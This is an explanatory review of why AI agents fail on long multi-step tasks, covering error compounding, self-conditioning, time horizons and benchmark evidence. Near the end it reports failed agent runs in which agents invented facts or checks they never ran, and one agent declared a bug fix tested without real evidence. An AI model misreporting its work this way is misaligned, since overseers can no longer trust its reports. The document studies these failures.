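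This setup avoids two of the novices' difficulties. Robots do the practical work, and each round of measurements can expose a bad idea before the next round depends on it. The team also chose a protein that glows green, which gives a quick and clear signal. In Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, says that the best design for an experiment is usually hard to find and hard to verify. In a project without such a clear signal, the model's mistakes would be harder to detect.

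Developers now also test longer stretches of laboratory work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an evaluation by Sequitur Research of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out on its own. A simulation can test planning and the decisions between steps, but not the manual skills that the novices had to learn.

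## Do models fail at long chains even when each step is easy?

An agent can fail to complete a study because one step was too hard, or because there were so many easy steps that it got one wrong. Tests of whole workflows can't easily separate these causes, since longer workflows often contain harder steps too. Some researchers have therefore built artificial tasks in which every step stays simple and only the number of steps changes.

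The subject became contentious in June 2025, when *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested models on puzzles that take more moves as they get bigger, such as rearranging a stack of disks. It compared ordinary models with *reasoning models*, which are trained to write out long working before they answer. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds scored zero on the largest ones. This looked like a limit on what the models could work out. Sinha and colleagues proposed instead that the models may have known what to do and made a slip while doing it, because they followed the right plan for many moves before going wrong.

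### Keeping a running total

To test this, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt lists 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. If "alarm" is worth 88, "coach" −31 and "doubt" −64, the correct totals after those three words are 88, 57 and −7.

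The main experiment used seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, which had to answer immediately without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn. By turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken about 69 turns. Larger models went longer before reaching that point, even though the smaller ones had little room to improve on the first turn.

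The models made almost no errors when they only had to look up words or add two numbers. Most errors came when they had to do both while keeping track of the total. Around a tenth of the answers counted as wrong because they broke the required format. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) later tested the same Qwen3 models and found that they could maintain a written counter when each step only added one. So a small change in what a step involves can determine whether a model completes a long chain.

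### Errors planted in the history

Sinha and colleagues also found that accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. They counted a turn as right if the model added the correct number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so one early mistake didn't make every later turn count as a failure.

Accuracy likely fell for two reasons. The conversation was getting longer, and it was filling up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with invented ones, chose what share would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when all the past answers were correct, so length alone reduced accuracy. It dropped further when more of the past answers were wrong. They call this second effect *self-conditioning*, in which a model becomes more likely to make mistakes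 after seeing its own earlier mistakes. They suggest this happens because a language model learns to produce a likely continuation of a text, and a wrong answer is a likely continuation of a series of wrong answers.

Larger models could handle long chains, but errors in their history still made them less accurate. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, all several times the size of the models in the main experiment, were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors planted in that history rose.

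*Pigeonholing* (2026) found a similar effect on other kinds of questions. Performance fell by 10% to 42% after one earlier mistake in the conversation, and by 24% to 62% after five. On multiple-choice questions, the planted mistakes were randomly chosen wrong options, so the models weren't just repeating errors they already tended to make. The models also became more confident after seeing an answer, even a wrong one.

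Self-conditioning, in which one error leads to others, begins only after a model's first mistake. By then the run has already failed, so self-conditioning doesn't explain why Qwen3-32B lasted fewer than 15 turns. It does lower the step score, and it should make recovery harder in tasks where an agent could still fix its mistakes.

In this task, models lasted longer when the team hid their mistakes by keeping only the most recent turns in view. This works because the model needs only the latest total. In research, though, an error also leaves traces outside the conversation. If someone deleted the agent's notes about the "first date" column in the bird study, the wrong yearly averages would still be in its files, and the agent would have lost a clue to their source. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) makes this objection to the earlier experiments,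 which planted errors in a record that had no real files or tools behind it.

### What reasoning changes

The Qwen3 models did not show self-conditioning when they could reason before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Training that rewards correct results may weaken the tendency to continue whatever came before. The software also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, which may make each new answer more independent. Asking an ordinary model to think step by step did not remove self-conditioning.

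Reasoning also let models handle far more steps at once. In another test, models received a list of words in one message and had to give the final total. Without written working, even very large models couldn't reliably add more than about six numbers. For the reasoning models, the test measured the longest list each could add correctly at least 80% of the time. The last column of the table below gives the constant error rate that would produce that result if errors were independent.

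| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 words | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 words | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words | 1 in 540 |

The lengths are approximate because the team used only 20 to 50 samples for each of these models. The results are also from 2025, and all four companies have since released newer models. But a model that can add 2,176 numbers in a row without a calculator does not have a general inability to follow long procedures.

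The numbers in a sum can be added in any order, so a model could in principle add many of them at the same time. The team therefore repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, where the order matters. The models couldn't multiply even two matrices without writing out their working, but they managed much longer chains when they did.

### The same model on three kinds of step

A model's error rate on one simple task is a poor predictor of its error rate on another. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on chains of 5 to 50 steps in three tasks. In the first, the model tracks seven variables, each holding a different digit, while instructions move or change the digits. In the second, it rotates and shifts the numbers in a three-by-three grid. In the third, ten people form alliances and rivalries, each new relationship can imply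 others, and the model describes at the end how one person sees another.

Chapra and colleagues fitted the product rule for *N* equally hard steps, *p*ᴺ, to each model's results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fitted success rates per step were 98.7% for the variables, 92.9% for the grid and 86.3% for the alliances. By the formula for the 50% length, the model should have an even chance of finishing about 53 steps of the first task, 9 of the second and fewer than 5 of the third. A step in any of these tasks takes only a line or two to describe, but the error rate per step is about ten times as high for the alliances as for the variables.

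The table compares the accuracy that Chapra and colleagues measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with what the fitted formula gives. Every measured figure comes from 40 attempts, so it could be off by 12 to 16 points.

| Steps | Variables: measured | Variables: formula | Grid: measured | Grid: formula | Alliances: measured | Alliances: formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98% | 94% | 58% | 69% | 35% | 48% |
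| 10 | 90% | 88% | 25% | 48% | 5% | 23% |
| 20 | 68% | 77% | 8% | 23% | 0% | 5% |
| 30 | 58% | 68% | 10% | 11% | 8% | 1% |
| 50 | 55% | 52% | 10% | 3% | 5% | Below 1% |

The formula describes the variables task well. On the grid task, it overestimates accuracy for chains of 5 to 20 steps and underestimates it for the longest ones. From 35 steps onwards, the model succeeded 12% of the time, while the formula predicts about 5%. Chapra and colleagues report that the formula explains more than 90% of the variation in accuracy on these two tasks, but that can't be true for this model on the grid task.

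Some grid sequences may be much easier than others, which would produce this pattern because models would fail the hard ones early and solve the easy ones at any length. Lucky answers could also produce it. In the benchmark, 14.5% of all correct answers came after the model had made a mistake at an earlier step. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that share was 8% for the variables, 21% for the grid and 56% for the alliances.

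Chapra and colleagues define *p* as the success rate when the work so far is correct, so what happens after the first error can't change the chance of an error-free chain. They expect the formula to be too optimistic in general because one error corrupts everything after it, but that reasoning doesn't hold for error-free chains.

All five models are old, and none was a reasoning model. Given how much reasoning helped with the running total, current models would probably do far better. Scores on the alliances task also depended on how it was presented. At 15 steps, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0% both with the standard instructions and when it had to restate everyone's relationships after each step, but 20% when the output had a numbered slot for each person.

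### Long chains with scientific content

*LongCoT*, a benchmark released in April 2026, applies the same idea to harder material. Experts designed its 2,500 problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. Each problem has a short question and an answer that is easy to check, but solving it takes a network of dependent steps and can require tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Frontier models can manage each step individually, but at release GPT-5.2 solved 9.8% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro 6.1%.

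The benchmark's designers conclude that the failures come from the length of the reasoning and not from any single step. But a model can still get manageable steps wrong occasionally. A model that got each step right 95.5% of the time would solve about 10% of 50-step problems, even with no special weakness in long reasoning. The model also has to choose the steps itself, which Sinha and colleagues' task doesn't require. Both scores are for models that are now about a year old. Developers have since improved reasoning models a great deal, so 9.8% is a poor guide to what the best models can do in December 2026.

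In LongCoT, a model works by reasoning alone. *SciAgentGym* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 1,780 scientific tools, such as programs that calculate a molecule's shape, and 259 tasks in physics, chemistry, materials science and the life sciences. An agent succeeds at a task only if it answers every sub-question correctly. The table shows success rates by the number of steps in the task.

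| Model | Up to 3 steps | 4 to 7 steps | 8 or more steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.8% | 38.4% | 34.6% |
| Grok 4.1 | 50.0% | 43.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.4% | 36.5% | 20.3% |
| o4-mini | 51.0% | 35.0% | 11.7% |
| Average of all models | 47.4% | 28.0% | 16.4% |

Longer tasks were clearly harder, but the steps weren't easy. Shen and colleagues discarded any task that four leading models solved more than half the time, and the average model still failed most of the shortest tasks that remained. Success also fell no faster with length than it would if each step had the same independent chance of failure. GPT-5 solved 58.8% of the shortest tasks. If those tasks had three equally hard steps, it would finish eight such steps about 24% of the time, but it solved 34.6% of the tasks with eight or more. Its success rate barely changed between the medium-length tasks and the longest.

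The models differed more in how they dealt with errors. Shen and colleagues analysed 6,617 errors and found that the median model responded to only 32.9% of the error messages it received, and corrected the specific faulty setting in 6.6% of cases. Agents in Kraishan's experiment flagged most explicit tool errors, so noticing an error message may be much easier than responding to it usefully. The models Shen and colleagues tested were also older, and several were small.

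Weaker models often repeated nearly the same call. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 16.6 tool calls per task and solved 23.4% of the tasks, while GPT-5 averaged 3.4 calls and solved 41.3%. The chance that Qwen3-VL-8B would follow a mistake with a correct action fell from 29% early in a task to 10% later. For Claude Sonnet 4, that chance rose from 40% to 57%, fell to 9% at steps 8 and 9, and then recovered to 63%. Shen and colleagues interpret the drop as a difficult phase in the middle of long tasks. Because only some runs reach those steps, the drop could also be due to chance or to which tasks last that long.

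Training models to repair errors seems to help. Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on examples of successful tool use, and its success rate rose from 23.4% to 26.6%. When the examples also included failed calls followed by corrections, the rate rose to 30.1%.

### How often current models fail at easy questions

Most of the models in these experiments are at least a year old. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how often much newer ones still fail on 544 questions that most people find simple. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four that test the same skill with different details. Each model answered every question six times, without tools. From these answers, Kelly and colleagues estimated how often a model would be right at least once in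 four tries, and how often it would be right on all 16 tries at a group of four questions.

| Model | Right on one try | Right at least once in four tries | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 18.6% |

Extra tries barely help GPT-6.2 Astra. It fails about 2.2% of the time with one try and 2.1% with four, because its errors come almost entirely from a few questions that it gets wrong every time. If the 16 tries at a question had been independent, it would have gotten all of them right only about 70% of the time. An agent that repeats an easy step in the middle of a study may therefore just repeat its mistake.

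Errors on different questions were close to independent, even within a group of four similar ones, so multiplying the success rates for each question gives a reasonable estimate for a chain of different questions like these. At 97.8% per question, GPT-6.2 Astra would get ten in a row right about 80% of the time and 31 in a row about half the time.

Models are probably more reliable than that on ordinary easy steps, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Individual volunteers working with pen and paper correctly answered 90.8% of the original questions, one from each group, which is lower than the one-try score of every leading model in the table.

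About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, most often by misjudging a position or direction or by miscounting objects. More reasoning did little to reduce these errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort was raised from low to high, the share of questions it answered correctly in all 16 tries rose from 55.1% to 97.5% for mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% for visual ones. A research agent that works with tables and code should therefore make fewer of these errors than one that counts cells or reads values off a plot.

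In 42 answers, smaller models also worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote down a different one. GPT-5.4 made a similar mistake on one of the GeneBench problems.

### What simple chains leave out

An agent in a real study doesn't need to add 2,176 numbers without tools, because it can write one line of code that gets the sum right every time. Sinha and colleagues describe improvement on their task as necessary, though not sufficient, for long real-world jobs, but access to tools makes it doubtful that the improvement is necessary, at least for arithmetic. Their stronger point is that much reasoning is too loosely defined to turn into a program, and that an agent still has to call the right tools in the right order.

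The running-total task also doesn't test for the kind of mistake that ruined the bird study, because the prompt specifies which word to use and its value. A model could almost never err on this task and still misread a column, so GPT-5's error rate of 1 in 9,800 can't be used as the error rate for a research step. Real projects also give the agent chances to repair its work, while most of these tests stop counting at the first error.

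Evidence from more realistic tasks is less clear. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write programs that simulate three-dimensional scenes in which one event sets off the next. On chains of 13 stages, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code scored about a fifth of what they scored on short chains. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less in the Codex scaffold, so the loss depended partly on the software around the model. However, the stages weren't equally easy, and long chains may be harder to simulate for reasons other than their length.

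Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in another team's collection of failed agent runs, by searching for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimate that something like it occurred in 20% of the failures on GAIA, a test of general research questions, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% in a simulated household. These estimates are judgements from reading the runs, and there was no comparison with agents that had a clean history. An agent may also repeat a failed search because it can't come up with a better one.

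## Do real failures follow the product rule?

Under the product rule, even a tiny risk of a fatal error at each step makes a long enough job almost certain to fail. Some researchers take this as a basic limit on language models. Others have compared the prediction with agents' actual performance and found success rates both above and below it.

### LeCun's argument about word-by-word generation

The best-known version of the claim comes from Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and, at the time, Meta. It applies to tokens (words or parts of words), which a language model writes one at a time, rather than to the steps of a study. In his lecture slides *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) assumes that each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. By the product rule, an answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ.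 If *e* is 1%, a 1,000-token answer is correct about once in 23,000 attempts. LeCun concludes that models of this kind are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model can never recover from an error. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

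The argument doesn't require errors to be independent. If *e* is the chance of a fatal error given that none has happened yet, the chain rule applies exactly. But *e* must then stay above some fixed level however long the answer gets. If it started at 1% and halved with every token, the risks would add up to less than 2%, and an answer of any length would be correct at least 98% of the time. *e* should also count only the mistakes the model never repairs, since a model that writes a wrong line and corrects it two lines later can still reach the right answer.

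GPT-5.6 Sol's results on GeneBench-Pro are hard to reconcile with a fixed *e*. Its pass rate was 28.7% when it used about 33,000 tokens per problem. From that result, LeCun's formula would predict a 59% pass rate at 14,000 tokens, but the model passed only 22.5% at the setting where it used 14,000. The extra tokens evidently helped more than they hurt.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reply to LeCun that most tokens hardly matter. They cite measurements suggesting that only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant parts of the text, and propose separate error rates for these key tokens and for the rest:

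P(correct) ≈ (1 − *e*_key)ᵏ × (1 − *e*_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here *k* is the number of key tokens. If 90 tokens in 1,000 are key, each with a 1% error rate, and the others are always right, the whole text is correct 40% of the time. This improvement comes from having fewer errors in total. If the same ten expected errors all fell on the 90 key tokens, the chance of a correct text would be slightly lower than if they were spread evenly over all 1,000. And if key tokens stay at 9% of the text, success still declines exponentially with length, just more slowly. Arbuzov and colleagues avoid that conclusion by supposing that *k* grows more slowly than *n*, since even a long argument may depend on a limited number of decisions. That's plausible, but they present it as a hypothesis, and nobody has measured *k* and both error rates on the same benchmark.

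Another common reply to LeCun is that any probability distribution over texts can be written as a series of next-token predictions, so predicting one token at a time doesn't limit what a model can represent. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that this doesn't answer LeCun's objection, which is about real models that are slightly wrong at each token, rather than a perfect next-token predictor.

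### A half-life for AI agents

A token is a poor unit for measuring a research task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. He used data that Kwa and colleagues at METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, published in March 2025.

METR collected 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, and measured how long people took to do them. It ran AI agents on the same tasks and fitted a curve of each agent's success rate against task length, measured by the time people took. An agent's *time horizon* is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent at the time, had a time horizon of 59 minutes. The time horizon of the best agents had been doubling about every seven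 months.

Ord's explanation for the shape of these curves uses the *hazard rate*, the chance of failing at the next moment given no failure so far. Suppose it is constant. An agent that has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work then has a 50% chance of getting through Tuesday's if Monday went well, and a 25% chance of finishing both. Doubling the length of a task always squares the success rate. If *T* is the 50% time horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

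S(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*)

This is the product rule with minutes in place of steps. Nobody needs to decide where one step ends and the next begins, because six ten-minute tasks carry the same total risk of failure as one hour-long task. *T* behaves like the half-life of a radioactive atom, which is equally likely to decay in the next minute no matter how long it has lasted.

Setting S(*t*) equal to a required success rate *p* and solving for the length gives

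*t* = *T* × log₂(1/*p*)

For *p* = 80%, log₂(1/0.8) is 0.32, so the 80% horizon is about a third of *T*. For *p* = 99%, it is 0.0145, so the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of *T*. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the formula gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, reasonably close to the 15 minutes METR measured, and a 99% horizon of 51 seconds. If horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does.

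Ord drew these curves over METR's published charts for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well as METR's own curves, which have two adjustable numbers instead of one. He didn't run a formal statistical comparison. He also thought the fit suggested that long tasks are chains of subtasks, where failing any one fails the whole task, and that agents rarely recover from mistakes. The second inference is weaker, because an agent that repaired nine out of ten mistakes at every stage of a task would also have a constant hazard rate, only a lower one.

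### Why Ord changed his mind

Ord noticed in 2025 that people didn't fit his formula. In METR's data they completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of those that took 12 hours. With a constant hazard rate, their success rate at 12 hours would be 0.4%. (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, but by his own formula that is the figure for six hours.)

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which statisticians often use for the lifetimes of machines and patients. Written in terms of the 50% horizon, it is

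S(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*T*)ᵏ)

The new number *k* (unrelated to the number of key tokens) controls how the hazard rate changes as the task goes on. If *k* is 1, the rate is constant and the formula is the same as Ord's. If *k* is above 1, the rate rises, as it does for a part that wears out. If *k* is below 1, the rate falls. For example, with a *k* of 0.7, it drops by about 19% with each doubling of the time survived.

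In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord describes Hamilton's estimates of *k* as clustering around 0.6 for models, with about 0.37 for people. He concluded that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate" after all, mainly because *k* was significantly below 1 for every model.

| Task length | Constant hazard (*k* = 1) | *k* = 0.7 | People (*k* = 0.37) |
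|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of *T* | 84% | 77% | 66% |
| *T* | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times *T* | 6% | 16% | 31% |
| Eight times *T* | 0.4% | 5% | 22% |

An agent with a *k* of 0.7 therefore does better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicts, but worse on short ones. Its 99% horizon is about 1/420 of *T* instead of 1/70, so such an agent with a ten-hour time horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about a minute and a half.

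Even that figure depends heavily on the choice of curve. METR's own curve, the log-logistic, fits the data slightly better than the Weibull. The two nearly agree around the 50% horizon, but the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the log-logistic's. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, and he calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". METR would need data from many more attempts at tasks that agents almost always complete to determine which curve is right.

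### Do agents become more reliable, or are some tasks easier?

A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce a falling hazard rate, as Ord warned in a footnote to his first essay. The falling rate therefore does not by itself show that an agent that has survived the first hour has understood the job and is unlikely to go wrong later.

Suppose an agent's hazard rate is constant within each task, but its half-life is 15 minutes on half of the tasks and four hours on the other half. Overall, it succeeds about 50% of the time at a task length of 45 minutes. At three hours it succeeds 30% of the time, whereas a single 45-minute half-life would predict 6%. Nearly all of those three-hour successes are on tasks with the four-hour half-life. Someone fitting one curve to these results would find a falling hazard rate, although the agent never becomes more reliable during any task.

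Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this problem is general. If a Weibull fit to the results of many different tasks gives a *k* below 1, the true *k* within each task could be that value or anything higher, including values above 1. Hamilton's fit is therefore compatible with hazards that fall, stay constant or rise as an agent works, and more data of the same kind wouldn't help determine which.

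An agent that finds some tasks much harder than others will tend to either succeed every time or fail every time when it repeats a task. Zhao reports that Nguyen and Fithian found all successes or all failures in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Tasks of the same length clearly differ a great deal in difficulty.

Zhao tests this by comparing two separate attempts at a one-hour task with one attempt at a two-hour task that is equally hard per hour. If the hazard is constant within each task, the total risk is the same, so agents should succeed in both one-hour attempts as often as in the single two-hour attempt. If the hazard falls during a task, the second hour is safer than a fresh first hour, so agents should succeed more often in the two-hour attempt. If it rises, they should succeed in both one-hour attempts more often.

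Zhao found no evidence of a falling hazard in two releases of METR's data. For the models with the longest time horizons, the main analysis suggested a rising hazard in all five cases in the older release and nine of ten in the newer one. That result is fragile, because it held in three of the five older cases and none of the ten newer ones when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people doing.

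The task times cause other difficulties too. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), METR generally set the times in its newer collection of 228 tasks by having software engineers make about four attempts at each task and averaging the times of the successful ones. For 29% of the tasks, it had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated how hard each task was for AI systems. Difficulty hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes of human time but rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore a much smaller step for an AI system than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. A hazard rate per human minute may reflect which tasks METR included as much as how agents fail.

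### When the same step is harder in a longer task

Ord's and Hamilton's models and Zhao's test all assume that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao checked an assumption of this kind with chains of simple arithmetic. At each step, a model multiplies the last result by a number from one list and adds a number from another. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 of these chains eight times at 24 steps and eight times at 48. Both versions of each chain had the same first 24 steps.

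Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 87% of runs when they were the whole task, but in only 72% when 24 more steps followed. The product rule predicts that it would finish 76% of the 48-step chains (0.87 squared), which is more often than it got even the first half right. The effect was larger in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, whose accuracy on the first 48 steps was about 32 percentage points lower in 96-step chains than in 48-step chains. In both models, the largest single cause seemed to be the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, even though these added only 144 tokens for Qwen3-8B. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and asked for the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate fell to about that of a short chain.

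These are small models doing arithmetic without tools, but a similar effect may explain some results for agents. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. For tasks about four times as long, the product rule predicts 33.0%, but the model completed 22.2%. The paper attributes the shortfall to correlated errors, since an agent that forms a wrong hypothesis tends to stick to it. But if a single error is enough to fail a run, correlated errors would raise the completion rate above the prediction. Lin, Lan and colleagues show that the true rate is higher than the product when success so far makes success on the next step more likely.

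*Beyond pass@1* also reports that GLM-4.5 Air stopped before finishing the first subtask in 1% of runs on short tasks and 25% of runs on very long ones. No earlier subtask could have caused those failures, so a better explanation may be that the longer tasks began with harder work or that their length made the same work harder. Qwen3 30B isn't typical of the ten models in the study, which averaged 76.3% on short tasks and 50.5% on long ones. The fourth power of the short-task average would give only 34%.

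Direct measurements of accuracy during a run are hard to interpret. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that agents got 58% of steps right in the first third of long runs and 44% in the last third, and interprets this as a rising hazard. But those averages include runs that had already gone wrong. If agents rarely recover, as the same paper finds, accuracy will fall over a run even if the hazard of a first error stays constant, and self-conditioning could lower it further. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a coding agent based on GPT-4 whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but 57.2% after a failed edit. The failure may have made the next attempt harder, or the agent may have been working on harder code.

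### A direct test on software workflows

The clearest test of the product rule would have agents do each part of a job separately, then the whole job, in the same setting. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) did this for application programming interfaces (APIs), which programs use to request data and actions from one another. The team, at the software company Postman, generated 13 simulated services and a series of subtasks for each. In one subtask, a nightly data download has failed because a login token has expired, and the agent has to renew the token, fetch the current reading and report it with its reference number. Nineteen models attempted 241 separate subtasks and 226 chains of up to 20 subtasks, five times each.

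GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the subtasks when it did each one separately. If failures were independent, it would pass 0.949²⁰, or about 35%, of the 20-subtask chains. It passed 72.7% of the 11 chains of that length. With so few chains, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45.5% to 90.9%, but even the low end is above 35%.

The other models showed the same pattern. For a fairer comparison, Wan and colleagues left out two services whose longest chains no model passed, and calculated the prediction from each model's success rate on each service. For chains of two subtasks, the product rule predicted a success rate of 84.4%, and the actual rate was 84.3%. For chains of 20, it predicted 41.4%, and the actual rate was 74.4%.

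Wan and colleagues give two reasons for the gap, and the first is an artefact of the grading. A chain passes if the last subtask's answer and final state are right, along with any earlier results the grader treats as essential. An agent can therefore often pass without doing all 20 subtasks. The median successful run on the nine remaining services used 14 tool calls, fewer than one per subtask. At GPT-5.5's rate of 94.9% per subtask, the product rule would predict a pass rate of 72.7% for about six independent subtasks. If only six of the 20 effectively counted, the grading alone would explain the whole gap.

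The other reason is that success on different subtasks tends to go together. A model that copes with the early parts of a service usually copes with the later ones, so failures gather in particular places. The results for the 20-subtask chains show how strongly:

| Services | Share of 20-subtask chains passed, all 19 models |
|---|---|
| Seven of the 11 | 92% |
| One | 18% |
| One | 4% |
| Two | 0% |

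On most services a chain of 20 subtasks was about as easy as a single one, but on four the models rarely or never passed, which doesn't look like a steady risk at every step. In the 18% and 4% cases, nearly every failed run had left the service in the correct final state and then submitted a wrong or incomplete answer. The two services with no passes may have a different problem, because their instructions didn't mention some of the earlier steps that the grader checked. A reference solution passes them, so the tasks are possible, but it isn't clear whether the models or the instructions are at fault.

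Wan and colleagues conclude that length matters mostly because a longer chain is more likely to include a part the agent can't complete. They can't say how much of the gap comes from this and how much from the lenient grading. Regrading the released transcripts for all 20 subtasks might not separate the two, because agents are given one overall goal and may reasonably skip subtasks it doesn't require.

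These are also software workflows, and they are easier than research in one respect, because Wan and colleagues made sure that an agent could learn every requirement from the documentation or a truthful error message. In the bird study, the agent gets no message that "first date" is the wrong column.

### When the rule is too low and when it is too high

The table compares the product rule's predictions with the results of several of the tests covered so far. It also gives the source of the success rate used in each prediction, because the source matters.

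| Test | Source of the success rate | Product rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| APIFlow-Bench, GPT-5.5, 20 subtasks | Subtasks done alone | 35% | 72.7% |
| ARE-bench, GPT-6.1 Sol, about 16 checklist items | Items graded in the same runs | 31% | 66.2% |
| *Beyond pass@1*, Qwen3 30B, tasks four times as long | Short tasks | 33% | 22.2% |
| Zhao's arithmetic, Qwen3-8B, 48 steps | 24-step chains | 76% | Below 72% |
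| *h1*, weaker version, two mathematics problems | Single problems | 69% | 12.7% |

The rule predicts too little success when failures are concentrated in a few tasks or runs. This is usual when the step score and the full-completion rate come from the same runs, as in ARE-bench. The rule also predicts too little success if the agent can repair mistakes during a full run but couldn't when the steps were measured one at a time, or if the grader of the full run checks only some of the steps. In AstaBench the rule predicted too much success, 3% against an observed 1%, but the benchmark has too few studies to tell whether the difference is meaningful.

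The product rule predicts too much success when the success rates for each step come from short or isolated tests and the same steps become harder inside a longer job. The agent may have to find the relevant number in a longer prompt, or carry a result from one problem to the next, which a single problem never requires. Tests of single steps also usually supply correct inputs, so their success rates don't reflect errors that an agent would carry over from its own earlier work.

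Both kinds of error are likely in a scientific study, and they partly cancel, but nobody has measured by how much. An agent that passes 95% of separate research subtasks might complete far more or far less than 36% of 20-step studies. To find out more with little extra effort, Zhao suggests that benchmarks record whether each run is still correct at a few fixed points and include shorter and longer versions of the same task.

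## Why are errors not caught, and what reduces them?

Recording at fixed points whether a run is still correct would show when agents go wrong, but not why nobody notices. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, November 2026) examines both questions. It traces 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems back to the earliest mistake that led to each failure.

The tasks were general questions and programming jobs, not scientific studies. A Claude model read every run and recorded what went wrong, and the team has not yet had people repeat the model's work. The one partial check uses 88 runs in which other researchers had already marked the decisive mistake. The model's answer was within one step of theirs in 52 of them.

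In those 88 runs, the earliest mistake typically came 18% of the way through, and about two-thirds of the run then passed before the failure showed. Across all 95 runs, 42% of the mistakes were wrong decisions by agents that had enough information to make the right one. In 26% of runs, an agent made something up, such as a fact it had never looked up or a check it had never run. Misread or ignored observations, the mistakes most similar to the wrong-column error in the bird study, accounted for 11%.

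In 68 of the 95 runs, evidence contradicted the mistake before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only 7 runs. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it but carried on. In one published example, an agent working on a bug in a plotting program ran a test that opened a window and printed nothing except an unrelated message about fonts. The agent reported that the bug was fixed, but added that the output it had shown was "just an example". The lead agent ignored the caveat, declared the fix tested and ended the job.

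### How often do agents repair a first mistake?

Agents, tools or checking programs flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs, and agents responded to some difficulty in 34, usually by making a new plan or trying again. None of these responses fully removed the original error, and only four removed part of it. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the assumption that had caused the error, so the same problem recurred in another form.

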